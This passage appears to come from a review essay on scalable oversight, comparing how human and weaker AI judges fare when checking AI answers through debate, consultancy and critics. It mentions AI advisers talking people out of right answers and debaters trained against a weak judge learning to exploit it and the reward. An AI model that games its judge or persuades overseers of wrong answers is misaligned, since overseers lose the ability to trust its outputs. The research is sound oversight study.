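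The study contains better evidence than this headline result. Two other groups read a debate and answered again before discussing it with other people or with AI models. Across all three groups, 157 of 324 people (48.5%) were right before the debate and 190 (58.6%) were right afterwards. Accuracy after the debate was clearly better than chance, and 58 people switched to the right answer while 25 switched away from it. Debate seems to help such judges by about 10 percentage points.

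In the table, people corrected a similar share of their wrong answers with debate as with consultancy. But they rarely gave up a right answer after a debate, whereas the single adviser talked 18 of 41 people out of one. Having an opponent may therefore help judges keep right answers more than it helps them fix wrong ones.

Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. After debates, confidence was a somewhat better guide to accuracy. In two of the groups combined, people who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. Only 28% of judgments were that confident, so an organisation that relied only on those would have to send nearly three quarters of its cases to someone else.

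When Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into threes, a majority vote was right 62.5% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence raised this to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

These judges lacked facts, but most of the disputed facts are easy to understand once stated, so the debates were still easier to judge than an argument about statistics. But they were harder to judge than the debates about stories, because a debater could invent evidence and the judge couldn't tell. No subject expert had checked the statements.

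### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

In both consultancy experiments, the adviser defended a wrong answer half of the time. A real chatbot usually gives its own best answer, which is usually right. A judge who always agrees with the chatbot is then as accurate as the chatbot, so it is much harder for a judge to do better than by always agreeing.

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments under these conditions. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions: one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on Lojban, an invented language. They gave an answer, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and then answered again. The instructions included the cross-examination methods that had seemed to help in 2022. When asked directly, the chatbot answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

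People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after talking with the chatbot, and the 71% was significantly below the 75% the chatbot scored alone. They learned much from the chatbot, but their own input made the answers less accurate than the chatbot's.

The paper gives enough detail to estimate how often people caught the chatbot's errors. The chatbot's direct answer was wrong on one question per person, or 192 in all, and people ended up with the right answer on 72 of them, a detection rate of 37.5%. Combined with the overall accuracy of 71%, this implies a false alarm rate of about 18% and a d′ of about 0.6. In 20 of the 72 cases, the chatbot had argued for the right answer during the conversation. Excluding those cases, the detection rate falls to 30%.

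The trained tutors in Chen and colleagues' study also rejected 30% of wrong advice and 18% of right advice. The subjects were different, but the similarity is striking because Recchia and colleagues had told people how to question the chatbot and given them no other task.

Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation, which amounts to a one-round debate. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but their improvement was not significantly greater. They did better on the questions that the chatbot got wrong, which are the cases that matter most for oversight, but this analysis was exploratory.

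The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. The researchers paid 106 British freelancers to each answer 48 questions on the same subjects. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of the participants also got a list of AI-written questions to investigate.

Lists of suggested questions didn't help. People who had a list were right 73% of the time, and people without one were right 74% of the time. Experts who reviewed the lists thought only about 40% of the questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

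More worryingly, participants became more confident in the AI's answer after searching the web, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and each one that checks out can make the conclusion seem more reliable. In the second wave of the experiment, even a bonus of $15 for each right answer didn't prevent the increase in confidence.

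Ten other people did the research without seeing an AI answer and were right 73% of the time, so the AI's answers brought no visible gain. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 people who had seen an AI answer. The group of ten was tiny and the researchers hadn't assigned people to it at random, but its scores were much more spread out than those of the 106. That would make sense if seeing the AI's answer pulled the scores of both good and bad participants towards the AI's accuracy.

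The authors knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a modern AI adviser that could choose its own answer. Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment wasn't such a test either, because they assigned the adviser its position.

### AI models as the weaker judge

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a weaker AI model as the judge. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues did this on nine kinds of task, including mathematics, logic and science, with 128 questions for each kind. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued before judges that ranged from a small open model, Gemma 7B, to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

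When judges couldn't see a relevant text, all except Gemma 7B did better with debate than alone. The benefit nearly disappeared when judges had the same information as the debaters. On the text-only tasks in this second group, GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and the weakest and strongest judges did worse.

They also let the adviser choose its answer. The judges then found the adviser about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made them much better at rejecting wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

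Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used this fairer comparison as their main test. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its own solution. In the debate condition, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

Judges were scored by macro-F1, the average of their F1 scores for finding right solutions and for finding wrong ones. If 70% of solutions are right, a judge who accepts every solution is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.41, because their F1 for finding wrong solutions is zero.

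| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic | Correct verdicts that the judge had checked, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | 14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | 15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
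| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

(With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first gain was 7.3 points.)

In the three pairs that benefited, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. They had become better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, which most remedies tried on learners didn't clearly achieve.

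Elasky and colleagues argue that this works only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. The last column shows what happened when judges didn't check. The gpt-oss judge usually worked through solutions itself when it had no critic, but with a critic it mostly summarised what the two sides had said. In those two pairs the critic was also no better than the judge, so we can't tell from five pairs which condition matters more.

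Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Further rounds of argument changed few verdicts, so a single criticism may be enough for this kind of task.

Carro and colleagues found less benefit when they showed their debates to AI judges.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
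| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma 3 4B were statistically significant. The paper's title slightly overstates the result, because one weaker model did correct its judgments. Most of these judges also knew the answers before the debate, so it could lower their accuracy much more than it could raise it.

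The researchers tried to make the models more like uninformed people by instructing them to hold a false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, while people who started with a false belief improved from 20% to 44%. But the researchers had instructed the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so the models may have been role-playing.

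### What an AI judge can show about people

An AI judge is useful for testing whether a debate contains enough information to settle a question. If a fairly weak model can find the right answer from the transcript, then the transcript contains enough information. Researchers can also show the same transcript to a different judge to separate the quality of the debate from the ability of the judge. Developers increasingly have cheaper models check stronger ones, so results with AI judges are directly relevant to that kind of oversight.

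Weak models acting as judges are a poor guide to how beginners would do. A "weak" model is weak only relative to another model, and may know more about law, medicine and programming than almost any single person. The judge in the best-performing programming pair could solve 65% of the problems itself, whereas a beginner may not be able to read the program at all.

AI and human judges also fail differently. People can get tired after reading many transcripts or lose interest because the pay is low. A model may favour text by a related model, or judge debates badly because developers trained it mainly to answer questions directly. Kenton and colleagues suspected that their AI judges had both of these problems.

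In the one study here that showed the same debates to human and AI judges, the people improved but most of the models didn't. Results with AI judges, whether null or positive, are therefore not strong evidence of how people would do.

### When the gap gets wider

Oversight has to work on systems that outperform their judges by more than current models do. Engels and colleagues (2025) studied this with AI models in four games: debate, the deception game Mafia, a search for hidden backdoors in code, and a simulated conflict. They measured the gap between overseer and overseen in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. If one player is rated D points higher than another, their chance of winning is

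1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

so an advantage of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time. As Elasky and colleagues summarise the results, debate did best at any given gap, but overseers succeeded less often in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

Recchia and colleagues describe the debate result more favourably. Stronger judges did better, and stronger debaters didn't make judges do worse. But they note that the questions stayed equally hard throughout, so a stronger judge may simply have known more of the answers. As AI gets stronger, people will use it on harder questions, where a judge's own knowledge will help less.

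Other experiments suggest that the gap can be too small as well as too large. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in the first programming pair with a model as strong as the critic, the benefit of debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the judge no longer needed much help. The smallest judges in both their study and Kenton and colleagues' study did not benefit from debate. Carro and colleagues think that debate may work best at an intermediate gap, though their human judges improved despite presumably facing the largest gap.

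It also matters which skills improve. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, replacing GPT-4 with skilled human debaters raised judges' accuracy from 78% to 84% in debates, but lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancies, where the arguer has no opponent. These differences are small and come from separate samples, but they are in the direction that supporters of debate would hope for.

Most of these debaters had only been told to argue well. They had little or no training in winning debates, and training an AI to win approval can make its errors harder to catch. Carro and colleagues cite two experiments from 2026 that did train debaters. In one, by Wells and colleagues, training with a weaker AI judge improved answers to mathematics problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, debate training led to less exploitation of the reward than a standard method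 that uses AI feedback. Debate may therefore reduce this exploitation without eliminating it.

### Judges and learners side by side

The table lists the human judges alongside some of the learners. An error counts as planted if researchers wrote it or told someone to argue for it.

| Study | What the judge lacked | Help given | Accuracy before and after | Planted errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, reading | Time to read | Conversation with a chatbot | 49% → 77% | No |
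| Michael and colleagues | The text | Two human debaters | About 50% → 84% | Yes |
| Michael and colleagues | The text | One human adviser | About 50% → 74% | Yes |
| Bowman and colleagues, exams | Specialist knowledge | Conversation with a chatbot | 57% → 75% | No |
| Carro and colleagues, main debate group | Facts about technology | Two AI debaters | 41% → 58% | Yes |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | Specialist knowledge | Conversation with a chatbot, with or without opposing arguments | 55% → 71% | No |
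| Chen and colleagues, tutors | Skill at judging praise | AI verdict, sometimes with reasons | 70% → 72% | No |
| Deutsch and Oca | Possibly some physics | None | No "before"; 86% of verdicts right | No |
| Li and colleagues | Understanding of statistics | Textbook and search engine | No comparable accuracy; about 15% of errors reported | Yes |

The accuracies aren't directly comparable, because some questions had four options and others two, and following a chatbot that is usually right raises any judge's accuracy. Judges who lacked a text or time gained 24 to 34 percentage points, while those who lacked knowledge gained 2 to 18. The largest gain in the second group came from the 2022 exam questions, where people could combine their own knowledge with information from the chatbot.

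The tutors and the judges questioned by Recchia and colleagues were explicitly asked to decide what was right, and they still missed at least three fifths of the AI's errors. So having something else to do can't explain all of the learners' failures. But the judges caught more than twice the share of errors that the statistics learners reported, which fits the idea that people who must give a verdict express doubts they wouldn't report with a button.

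The engineering students, who knew some physics, did better without any help from an AI than any of the judges who lacked specialist knowledge. This suggests that choosing judges who know some of the subject could help as much as improving the protocol, for as long as such people exist.

None of the human experiments tested debate on people who had all the evidence but couldn't follow it, like the beginner with the p-value. Researchers could easily test this in a statistics class by asking students to judge a set of right and wrong answers and giving half of the students a critic.
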